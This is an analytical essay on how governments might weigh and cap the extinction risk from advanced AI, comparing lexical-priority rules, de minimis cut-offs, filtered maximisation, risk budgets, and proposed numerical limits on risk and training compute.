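Suppose a government has two AI policies to choose from. The cautious one carries a 0.10% risk of extinction and leaves economic growth as it is. The ambitious one carries a 0.11% risk, but if it succeeds it will make everyone ten times richer and cure most cancers. If survival has absolute priority, the government must choose the cautious policy because its extinction risk is lower, even if the benefits of the ambitious one were a million times larger.

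The ambitious policy adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction. At Jones's value of life, avoiding that risk is worth about $1,000 to each person. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today would favour the ambitious policy by a wide margin.

Like DesRoches's "relative" infinite value, the lexical model gives up the axiom of continuity. Suppose a gamble leads to a rich future with probability λ and to extinction otherwise. Under continuity, there is some λ, perhaps 99.9999%, at which the gamble is exactly as good as the certainty of an ordinary future. In the lexical model there is no such λ, because any λ below 1 leaves some risk of extinction and makes the gamble worse than the ordinary future, while a λ of 1 guarantees the rich future, which is better.

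The model keeps the other standard axioms, including transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to also prefer X to Z. If no possible outcome is a catastrophe, u₁ is always 0 and the model becomes ordinary expected utility theory.

Since u₁ is finite, the model also avoids the problems of treating extinction as an infinite loss. Sunstein's complaint that strong precaution forbids every option does not apply to the model either, because the government may choose the option with the lowest risk, however dangerous the options are.

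### What the rule would require

Giving survival absolute priority is different from putting an absolute limit on AI. Suppose banning an AI system carried a 0.11% risk of extinction, because a secret project might build it anyway, while developing it under close supervision carried a 0.10% risk. A government that gave survival absolute priority would then have to develop the system, even at ruinous expense.

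The rule also covers risk over the long run. If accepting a one-time 5% risk from AI were the only way to halve the yearly risk from other threats, as in the earlier invented example, the rule would require accepting it, because doing so would improve humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years.

The lexical rule would also require extreme spending. In Jones's central case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety. A government that followed the rule would keep spending until more money stopped reducing the risk, or until the resulting poverty began to increase it.

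Steel and Bartha call extinction a "terminal" catastrophe, because nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference. Their rule minimises the expected number of disasters that can happen repeatedly, such as floods, whereas for terminal catastrophes it minimises the chance that one ever happens.

This affects which danger to tackle first. Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of extinction and nuclear war a separate 2% risk, so the chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.98, or 78.4%. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point raises that chance to 79.4%, while the same cut to the nuclear risk raises it to 79.2%. If both cuts cost the same, the government should start with AI. If the two risks were floods, the cuts would be equally useful.

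### A rough rule instead of invented numbers

Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend the model on practical grounds. Standard cost-benefit analysis needs a probability of extinction and a figure for how bad it would be, and nobody has reliable values for either. A simple rule that needs less information may lead to better decisions than an exact calculation based on guesses.

For example, suppose experts' estimates of the extinction risk from a new system range from 1% to 20%, but all agree that building it now is more dangerous than waiting five years. Under the lexical rule, we should wait, whichever expert is right. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne note that some of Bartha and DesRoches's examples require only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero.

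The model can also be a good approximation for someone who puts a finite value on survival. In Jones's example with γ = 2 and no medical gains, even infinite consumption can't justify an extinction risk above about 7%. If a project's risk is clearly higher than that and its only benefit is wealth, a planner who allows trade-offs will reject it, as the lexical rule requires.

This defence is convincing when one option is plainly more dangerous. It doesn't help in the choice between policies with estimated risks of 0.10% and 0.11%. If either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, nobody knows which policy is safer, yet the rule bases the decision entirely on that. Exact ties between such estimates will also be rare, so a government that followed the rule literally would hardly ever consider benefits.

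### Three ways to treat a risk

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that theories with lexical priorities can't deal with risk acceptably. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a theory should do about an act that has only some probability of violating the priority. He finds three possible answers:

- Forbid the act if there is any risk at all.
- Forbid it only if the violation is certain.
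- Forbid it if the risk is above some cut-off.

His main example is a view he attributes to Elizabeth Anscombe, that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If courts may take no risk of punishing an innocent person, they can never convict anyone, because some doubt always remains. But if the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, it will almost never apply.

A rule against any added risk of extinction from AI would forbid far more than training frontier models, because a new chip factory or a university course in machine learning might also make a catastrophe very slightly more likely. A rule that applied only when extinction was certain would forbid nothing, because no AI project is certain to kill everyone.

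That leaves a cut-off, which seems more sensible until someone takes several risks. Suppose courts may convict a defendant only if the chance of innocence is below 5%. Two defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent, so each conviction is permissible. But if the two cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the defendants is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%.

Judged as a single act, convicting both is forbidden.

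Huemer says this violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply when one act is right only if the other isn't done. For example, a bomb disposal expert might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but set it off by cutting both, so cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone. The principle does apply to the two convictions, because whether each is right doesn't depend on whether the other happens.

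Stefánsson's separately approved AI projects raise the same problem. If a government forbids any training run with an extinction risk above 0.1%, five independent runs at 0.09% are all legal, but together they carry a risk of

1 − 0.9991⁵ ≈ 0.45%,

which is four and a half times the limit.

A cut-off causes the opposite problem for safety measures. Suppose survival takes priority only when a measure would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and two independent safety programmes would each reduce it by 0.06 points. A large enough tax cut could outweigh either programme alone, but the two considered together would take priority over any tax cut. Huemer gives a similar example about funding two artists who might each produce a masterpiece.

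### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson argues that anyone who uses the lexical model must accept one of three bad results. Either a tiny difference between options has an extreme effect, or the model allows people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, or it sometimes forbids every option.

His first version of the argument is about harms that come in degrees. Suppose a government is deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic, and counts, say, 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its experts all expect at most 9,999 patients without a lockdown, so a large enough economic gain can justify staying open. Then an unreliable expert predicts 10,000. If there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain can justify staying open, even though his prediction is only one patient higher than the other experts' maximum.

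The government could avoid this by leaving the boundary vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. But then, for enough extra money each time, it should accept 10,000 patients, then 10,001, and so on up to 50,000. That many patients is plainly a catastrophe, so the last policy is worse than the first, even though the government preferred each policy to the one before. Its preferences are therefore circular. It could stop partway by declaring that neither of two neighbouring policies is permissible, but if those were the only options, it would have no permissible choice.

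This version of the argument doesn't seem to apply to extinction, because extinction doesn't come in degrees. A disaster that leaves a million survivors is different in kind from one that leaves none. The other form of existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control, is harder to separate from lesser harms. AI systems could take over a few important decisions or nearly all of them, and no single decision obviously marks the point where humanity loses control of its future.

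Stefánsson's second version is about probabilities, and it applies to extinction too. Before the first test run of CERN's Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN's safety review found no danger, because collisions of the same kind had happened naturally many times before. Opponents went to court to stop the collider, but the courts dismissed their claims.

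Stefánsson thinks they were right, but doubts that anyone could justifiably be 100% certain of that. If Rössler's warning deserved even the slightest weight, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, however valuable the science was.

An obvious reply is that the risk was de minimis, meaning so small that a decision rule should ignore it, but then a tiny change in the judges' beliefs could determine whether the experiment is permissible. Suppose the cut-off is one in a billion and the judges' estimate is just below it. If a second professor then agrees with Rössler, and this moves their estimate just above the cut-off, the experiment goes from permissible to forbidden whatever its benefits.

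A vague cut-off between negligible and serious risk leads back to circular preferences. Like the regulator who ignores small increases, a government might accept a long series of tiny extra risks, each in return for more GDP, because no single step turns a negligible risk into a serious one. It would end up with a risk of several percent and prefer the position it started from.

Laws often draw sharp lines. Someone can vote on their 18th birthday but not the day before, even though a day makes little difference to their maturity. A legislature can defend such a line because courts and citizens need a clear rule. The lexical model needs a stronger defence because it holds that no benefit could ever justify a risk just above its line. The need for clarity can explain why a law uses a fixed number, but it doesn't explain why that number should hold against every possible benefit.

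### Ignoring small risks

Officials in public health and risk assessment often use de minimis cut-offs, which are probabilities below which a risk is ignored. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) finds several problems with these cut-offs besides the sharp line they draw.

One problem with ignoring small probabilities is that the result can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Barrington imagines two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray, and each commander ignores any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside, so he can't fire it. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 civilians inside and the other with 101. Each building has a 0.2% chance of being hit, so she ignores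 both possibilities and fires.

An AI developer could exploit this by splitting one risk into several. If its model carried a 0.12% risk of extinction, the developer could report a 0.06% risk from engineered viruses and a separate 0.06% risk from a loss of control, each below a cut-off of 0.1%. In this case, the regulator should add up the risks from all routes before applying the cut-off, because extinction is equally terminal however it happens.

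A more serious problem is that ignoring small risks removes the reason to make them smaller. A government that treats every risk below 0.1% as zero has no reason to prefer a model with a 0.0009% risk of extinction to one with a 0.09% risk, even if the safer model costs no more. It also has no reason to pay for an emergency shutdown system, which would be useful only in the event it has decided to ignore.

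Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends a more flexible cut-off. He imagines an official who sets a speed limit and gives public safety lexical priority over passengers' enjoyment. The official ignores any possibility that is sufficiently less likely than the most likely alternative, which in his example means a ratio of 1 to 99. If a higher limit leaves a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless and a 99.9% chance that they will be careful, the official ignores the first possibility and may raise the limit.

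A relative cut-off avoids a contradiction that fixed ones can cause. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning. Someone who ignored every chance below 1% would have to conclude that no ticket will win. With a relative cut-off, they would not rule out any ticket, because all are equally likely to win.

The ratio can also vary with the situation. Lee-Stronach would choose the cut-off that leads to the best decisions when an official follows it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available. This choice still puts the higher priority first. An official who investigated every conspiracy theory about road safety would have less time for real dangers, so she protects the public better by ignoring most of the theories.

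This is a good reason to disregard far-fetched warnings about extinction, perhaps including the one about the collider, but not to approve a training run with a 0.09% extinction risk. Once a regulator has identified that risk, ignoring it doesn't save much time, and the risk amounts to about 7 million expected deaths. A ratio of 1 to 99 would also be unsuitable for AI, since it would allow regulators to ignore an extinction risk of 0.9%. Stefánsson adds that a precise ratio is still a sharp line, so a tiny change in the odds can make an unlimited difference.

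### Filter first, then calculate

Barrington proposes a different method, filtered maximisation. A person first rules out every option that carries too much risk of violating a duty, then chooses the option with the highest expected value from the rest, counting the remaining risk in full.

In one example, killing someone has a value of −10 million, and an option fails if its expected value is below −1,000, so the highest acceptable risk of killing one person is one in 10,000. A man has to choose a car to drive to work. One is too dangerous to pass this test. Another passes because its risk of killing someone is one in a million. If a self-driving car would get him there equally well with an even lower risk, he should take it. With a de minimis cut-off, he would treat both cars that pass as harmless and have no reason to prefer the safer one.

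If a government set the filter at 0.1%, it would reject the ambitious policy, which carries a 0.11% risk, whatever its benefits. If the filter were 0.12%, both policies would pass, and the government would choose the ambitious one if its benefits outweighed the extra risk. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly sets an upper limit on risk and allows trade-offs below it.

Filtering also has odd results. Barrington describes a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, pointed at a woman. If the first chamber is the loaded one, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Someone who strictly refuses to kill would not pull the trigger if they knew which chamber was loaded, whichever one it was, because doing so would be either murder or pointless. Yet if they don't know,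 the risk of killing her is only 1%, so they should pull the trigger if the filter allows that risk and enough lives are at stake.

Another problem is that a developer could use chance to get a dangerous plan past a filter. Suppose the filter rejects any plan with an extinction risk above 0.1%, and a developer wants to train a system with a risk of 10%. The developer offers to toss seven coins and train the system only if they all land heads, which has a probability of one in 128. The whole plan then carries a risk of about 0.08% and passes. Barrington finds this kind of result hard to justify. A regulator could block the plan by assessing the risk again just before training, when it would be back to 10%.

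A filter on total risk can also reject a training run because of dangers that have nothing to do with it. Suppose the run adds 0.04 percentage points to the total risk and the limit is 0.1%. If nuclear war already poses a 0.05% risk, the run passes. If the nuclear risk rises to 0.08%, the same run fails, even though cancelling it wouldn't make nuclear war less likely. Barrington thinks someone who believes in absolute duties should accept this, because they care whether the total risk is too high.

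But if the nuclear risk alone were above 0.1%, every option would fail, including a complete ban on AI. Barrington leaves open what to do in such cases. A government could fall back on the lexical rule and choose the option with the lowest total risk.

### Counting training runs together

The five runs, each with a 0.09% risk, look less puzzling if a government judges its whole policy instead of each run. Allowing all five carries a 0.45% risk, which breaks the 0.1% limit. Lee-Stronach reaches a similar conclusion about dangers that everyone shares equally, such as a nuclear disaster. An official may care only about the chance that the disaster happens at all, and so should consider the total risk.

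Huemer objects that this approach would make criminal justice impossible. Suppose courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was one in 20,000. In a million such cases, they would still convict about 50 innocent people. The policy as a whole would be almost certain to convict someone innocent, so it would exceed any sensible limit on that risk.

That objection is weaker for extinction. A society can survive many wrongful convictions and can't do without courts, so closing them because one mistake was likely would be absurd. But humanity can't recover from extinction, so a government should worry about its total probability. The government can also stop approving frontier training runs without losing anything as basic as a justice system.

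Some defenders of absolute rights would apply the limit to each person's risk separately. This works fairly well for courts, where each defendant faces only a small chance of wrongful conviction. It doesn't help with AI, because all five runs endanger the same eight billion people. Each person's risk is therefore 0.45%, the same as the total.

The next difficulty is deciding whose acts to count. Huemer points out that if each jury had to consider the risks taken by earlier juries, the standard of proof would rise with every trial. If each jury counted only its own decisions, a defendant's fate could depend on which cases the jurors had heard before. Similarly, if five AI companies each had their own 0.1% limit, they could all go ahead. If they shared one limit, the first company could use up nearly all of it and block the other four.

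A shared limit would work like a budget. Regulators could keep a running total of risk and stop issuing permits when the budget ran out. Stefánsson doubts that they can assess all present and future projects together, but this method wouldn't require them to predict every project. However, a trivial project might use up part of the budget that a more valuable one needed later.

Measuring the risk would be a bigger obstacle. If the budget were 0.1% and developers wanted to do 50 training runs, each run could have a risk of only about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Nobody can currently estimate the risk from a new AI system that precisely. One budget also has to cover every country that trains such systems, because two countries with separate budgets of 0.1% could together create nearly twice that risk.

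### An exact theory and a workable rule

The exact lexical rule, with no cut-off, is more defensible as a theory than the softened versions. It never leads people to choose in circles, and it always permits at least one option if the number of options is finite. It also escapes Peterson's charge of incoherence, because it rejects the trade-offs his proof relies on. Its supporters must accept that the difference between a 0.10% and a 0.11% risk matters more than curing cancer. They can accept this without contradicting themselves, but few people would want to live under a government that applied the rule to every decision.

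Huemer would abandon lexical priority and give every reason a finite weight. If avoiding certain extinction has weight W, avoiding a probability p of extinction has weight p × W. Avoiding the extra risk of the ambitious policy then has weight W/10,000, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. This removes the paradoxes, but it means giving up the claim that survival may never be traded for wealth.

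Priority for survival is easier to defend as a practical rule. Stefánsson accepts that the lexical model may lead to better decisions than a calculation that requires unavailable figures. A government could reject any policy that was clearly more dangerous than an available alternative, without trying to distinguish a 0.10% risk from a 0.11% risk. It could assess the risk of each training run just before the run starts, add that risk to a shared total, and forbid further runs once the total reached a fixed cap. Below the cap, it would still weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. If every option exceeded the cap, it would choose the least dangerous one.

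A fixed cap on the risk to human survival would be a hard limit, and no company could exceed it by promising greater profits. But lexical priority can't determine where to set the cap, because taken strictly it always requires the lowest achievable risk. A government that settled for a 0.1% risk when it could have had 0.01% would presumably do so because it wanted the benefits of the riskier policy, so its cap wouldn't be fully absolute.

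## How much extinction risk could a limit allow?

A cap on extinction risk has to be above zero, because every policy leaves some risk, including a ban on AI. Suggested figures range from one in 10^22 a year to 1% a month. The strictest are based on what risk would be acceptable, and the loosest on what a government could achieve.

### Compton's three in a million

During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might start a chain reaction in the air or the sea and destroy all life. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 magazine article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly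 lower.

No known calculation produced such a figure. Three of the project's scientists gave no probability in a 1946 report, and argued that a burning region of air would always lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in the 1970s that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He later suggested that Compton had made the number up. Accounts also differ on the number. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller.

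The story is better evidence of what risk Compton would accept. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, although it made him look willing to gamble with humanity. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity. Although that sounds like an absolute rule, he still had an acceptable level of risk in mind. He was also weighing that risk against defeat in a world war rather than slower economic growth.

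### From nuclear waste to colliders

Kent was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to argue that the chance of this was below one in 50 million over ten years, and called that bound "safe and stringent". Another group described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

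Kent multiplied the first bound by the six billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. He thought the government would never have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a cautious society should regard a risk with that many expected deaths as at least as bad. The physicists had calculated only an upper bound, so the true risk may well have been zero. But Kent argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were as high as the bound.

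Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste, which told operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million. A typical accident of this kind might kill about five people. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so Kent divided the risk by a billion and got an acceptable extinction risk of 10^-15 a year. He then supposed that humanity could last another billion years at about its present size. Extinction would then prevent about 10^17 lives, ten million times the number of people alive, which lowers the limit to 10^-22 a year.

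The first step depends on counting total deaths. Rules like the British ones protect individuals, and a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million yearly risk of dying from it. A regulator who considered only individual risk could accept that, even though it means 8,000 expected deaths a year in today's population. The second step depends on giving people who may never exist the same weight as people alive now.

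Kent's limits also leave out benefits. He accepted that a collider might lead to a discovery that saved many lives, and that the probability of this could be much higher than 10^-15. Advanced AI could benefit billions of people, so this omission is a stronger objection to limits on AI than to limits on a physics experiment.

Officials at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a looser standard called the "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 km wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity. Kent put the resulting extinction risk at roughly one in a billion a year. He rejected the test's reasoning because an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die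 of natural causes.

### Figures for AI

In an interview quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a reactor meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He would require developers to prove that their systems meet the limit before releasing them. According to NDTV, he has also asked governments to set a separate limit for each type of harm.

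Russell based his limit on a comparison with the accepted risk of a meltdown rather than calculating it. The columnist Koch, reporting the same argument, puts that accepted risk ten times higher than Russell does, at one in a million, but gives the same limit for extinction, one in 100 million. Extinction is also far more than ten or a hundred times worse than a meltdown, so scaling by the number of deaths, as Kent did, would give a much stricter limit.

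Russell concludes that today's AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 0.1%. The same article quotes much higher estimates from three technology executives: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a limit that is much easier to meet. Its plan for slowing American AI development, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a rule that each company "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

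A risk of 1% a month adds up to

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

a year for one company. For five companies with independent risks, it comes to

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

a year. The combined risk would be lower if the same events tended to cause failures at several companies, but it couldn't be lower than 11% if even one company used its full allowance.

| Limit | Highest risk allowed | Expected deaths among 8 billion people, if catastrophe means extinction |
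|---|---|---|
| Compton, as reported by Buck | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
| Kent, counting living people | Well below 10^-15 a year | Fewer than 0.00001 a year |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, presumably a year | 8 to 80 a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | 1% a month per company | About 900 million a year per company |

Lifland and colleagues themselves call a risk of 1% a month "enormously high" and contrast it with the American aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. In their example, they suppose that once AI can fully automate software engineering, it might take only 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Without regulation, at full speed, those months would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They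 think regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, a 40% risk is about 1% per company per month.

That 1% is an average. They expect less danger early in the period and more towards the end, so the highest monthly limit would have to be above 1%.

A planner who could stop AI altogether would probably not accept a 40% risk, since Jones's model with γ = 2 allows only about 30% even if AI brings unlimited wealth and halves the death rate. The 1% cap makes sense only if the alternative is worse, for example because another country would build the system with fewer precautions. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the cap as other countries changed their policies. It would be a hard limit for companies, but the government could raise it if China sped up.

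### A ceiling and a deadline

A government that fears being overtaken has to limit delay as well as risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks when a government can guarantee both limits. His risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard rate of a permanent loss of human control, and his deadline requires each new level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late.

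In his model, capability F rises from 0, when AI automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. The hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the monthly danger of operating a model with capability F, and k(F) is the danger of each further gain in capability. The speed is how fast F is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both dangers.

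A pause removes the danger of building stronger models, but running the current one remains dangerous. It makes people safer in the long run mainly if researchers use the time to add to S. Nobody knows how much they would add per month, a rate Gan calls the productivity of safety research. If they learned nothing, slowing development could increase the risk. In one of his examples, a limit on research compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because companies spend longer running each dangerous model.

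Gan takes his main numbers from Lifland and colleagues. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30 months. The ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve the hazard almost six times to reach the ceiling. At the productivity Gan assumes, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.

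That fits within the deadline. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the same task takes more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the deadline and the risk ceiling. The government would have to accept either more danger or a longer delay. In Gan's simulations, keeping to the ceiling means a delay of 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

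Gan's solution is for companies to do only safety research for the first year. Their computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then develop AI at the original speed with an eighth of their compute instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

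At the 69% level, his plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. The loss comes early because companies provide no services for the first 30 months. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, a version with seven and a half months of initial safety work also leaves an 8% risk but reduces customers' loss to 4.1%.

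The ceiling alone doesn't guarantee such a low risk. If companies stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plan's risk is lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. Gan notes that a budget for total risk would limit the probability directly, which is a good reason to prefer it to a monthly cap.

These results follow from certain assumptions, and Gan says that his inputs are judgments, not estimates. He derived the productivity of safety research from a guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. His plan also assumes that companies obey, and that what researchers learn from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI improved, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than he assumes. Whatever the exact numbers, a strict ceiling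 conflicts with a deadline, because the ceiling requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge and the deadline limits the time for acquiring it.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan contrasts the 75% figure with a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and with medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The estimates differ partly because some are for extinction and others for a takeover, over different periods. A regulator enforcing a monthly cap would need much more precise estimates than these.

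Experience can't quickly show how large a company's risk is. A company with a 1% risk of catastrophe each month would have an 89% chance of getting through a year safely. At 0.01% a month, the chance would be 99.9%, so a safe year barely helps to distinguish the two risks. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can learn from failed parts and from crashes that leave most of the world unharmed.

Very low estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

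P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

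Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. One safety argument for the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning: the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, they still found the risk to be tiny.

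Bomb designers made a more harmful mistake with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

One objection is that a flawed argument may overstate the danger as easily as understate it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any error makes it too low. The objection is stronger for larger risks, because a small chance that the argument is flawed hardly changes an estimate of, say, 10%.

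The possibility of error makes Russell's limit very hard to meet. Suppose a developer's safety argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. To keep the risk below one in 100 million, the chance of extinction if the argument is flawed would have to be below one in 100,000, and someone would have to justify that figure too. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A physicist involved in its safety review spoke of odds below 10^-40, but the chance that the estimate is wrong must be far greater.

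This problem affects even the 1% cap, because arguments about AI are less reliable than arguments about particle physics. Suppose assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 20%. The overall risk is then about 2.1%, roughly twice the cap. These numbers are invented, but a 10% chance of serious error doesn't seem high for a field with no agreed theory of how its systems work.

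The result may also depend on how a regulator combines conflicting estimates. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 8%, the average is about 2.9% and the median is 0.5%. A 1% cap would stop the company if the regulator used the average, but not if it used the median. Companies would also have a reason to favour assessors who gave low figures. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the arguments against risk thresholds, and Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pressure the assessors.

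A second, independent argument makes the estimates much more reliable, because both arguments would have to fail. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons for thinking that black holes wouldn't destroy the Earth, each meant to hold even if the previous ones failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk while another looks for flaws, and checking a method's predictions against smaller, more frequent accidents. For example, AI assessors could forecast how often models would gain unauthorised access to computers, and regulators could then see whose forecasts were accurate.

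Rough figures can be useful in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against the fatal 1986 launch. Somebody had to decide whether to launch, and the engineers' imprecise judgments were the best evidence available. Similarly, a government that ignores estimates of AI risk because they are unreliable is still accepting some level of risk without knowing how high it is.

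Assessors could probably recognise a company whose risk was far above 1% a month, but no current method could show that a frontier system met Russell's limit of one in 100 million. Requiring developers to prove that they met it would therefore in effect ban any system with a plausible route to catastrophe. If regulators instead had to prove that a developer exceeded it, they might rarely be able to stop anyone.

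## How should a limit be set when nobody knows where danger begins?

Once a government has decided how much extinction risk to accept, it still has to turn that figure into a rule developers can follow, such as a cap on training compute. This is hard because nobody knows at what level of compute or capability the danger begins, a problem known as threshold uncertainty. Economists have studied the same problem in groundwater, fisheries and the climate, and their models can help identify when it is better to stop early and when to continue cautiously.

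### How large a safety margin?

Suppose everyone knows that training a model with 10^26 FLOP is safe, and that danger begins somewhere between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP. Suppose also that the danger point is equally likely to lie in each of the four tenfold steps in that range, and that passing it causes a catastrophe at once.

If the danger point is equally likely to lie in any of four steps, a developer that takes the first step, from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, takes a 1 in 4 chance of catastrophe. If nothing happens, the danger point must lie in one of the three remaining steps, so the next one carries a 1 in 3 chance. The one after that carries a 1 in 2 chance, and the last is certain to end in catastrophe. Each success makes the next step more dangerous because it leaves fewer places where the danger point could be.

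If the government accepts a total risk p, it can allow training with up to 10^(26 + 4p) FLOP. For a 1% risk, the limit is 10^0.04 times the safe level, or only about 10% higher. Gan cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, developers would use up the margin in less than a month.

They could also use it only once. If the government granted another 10% whenever nothing went wrong, 25 such increases would take developers to 10^27 FLOP, and the total risk would again be 1 in 4.

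The table shows the most compute a government could allow, as a multiple of the safe level, under different assumptions. The 7% row uses roughly the highest risk that unlimited wealth could justify in Jones's model with γ = 2.

| Accepted risk | Danger begins between 10^26 and 10^30 | Danger begins between 10^26 and 10^36 | 20% chance that danger begins between 10^26 and 10^30, otherwise never |
|---|---|---|---|
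| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 7% | 1.9 | 5.0 | 25 |

A wider range allows a larger increase only if it widens upwards, which spreads the probability of danger more thinly. If people also began to doubt that 10^26 FLOP was safe, there might be no margin. Russell's limit of one in 100 million would allow an increase of less than one part in ten million in the first case, which amounts to a ban on any increase.

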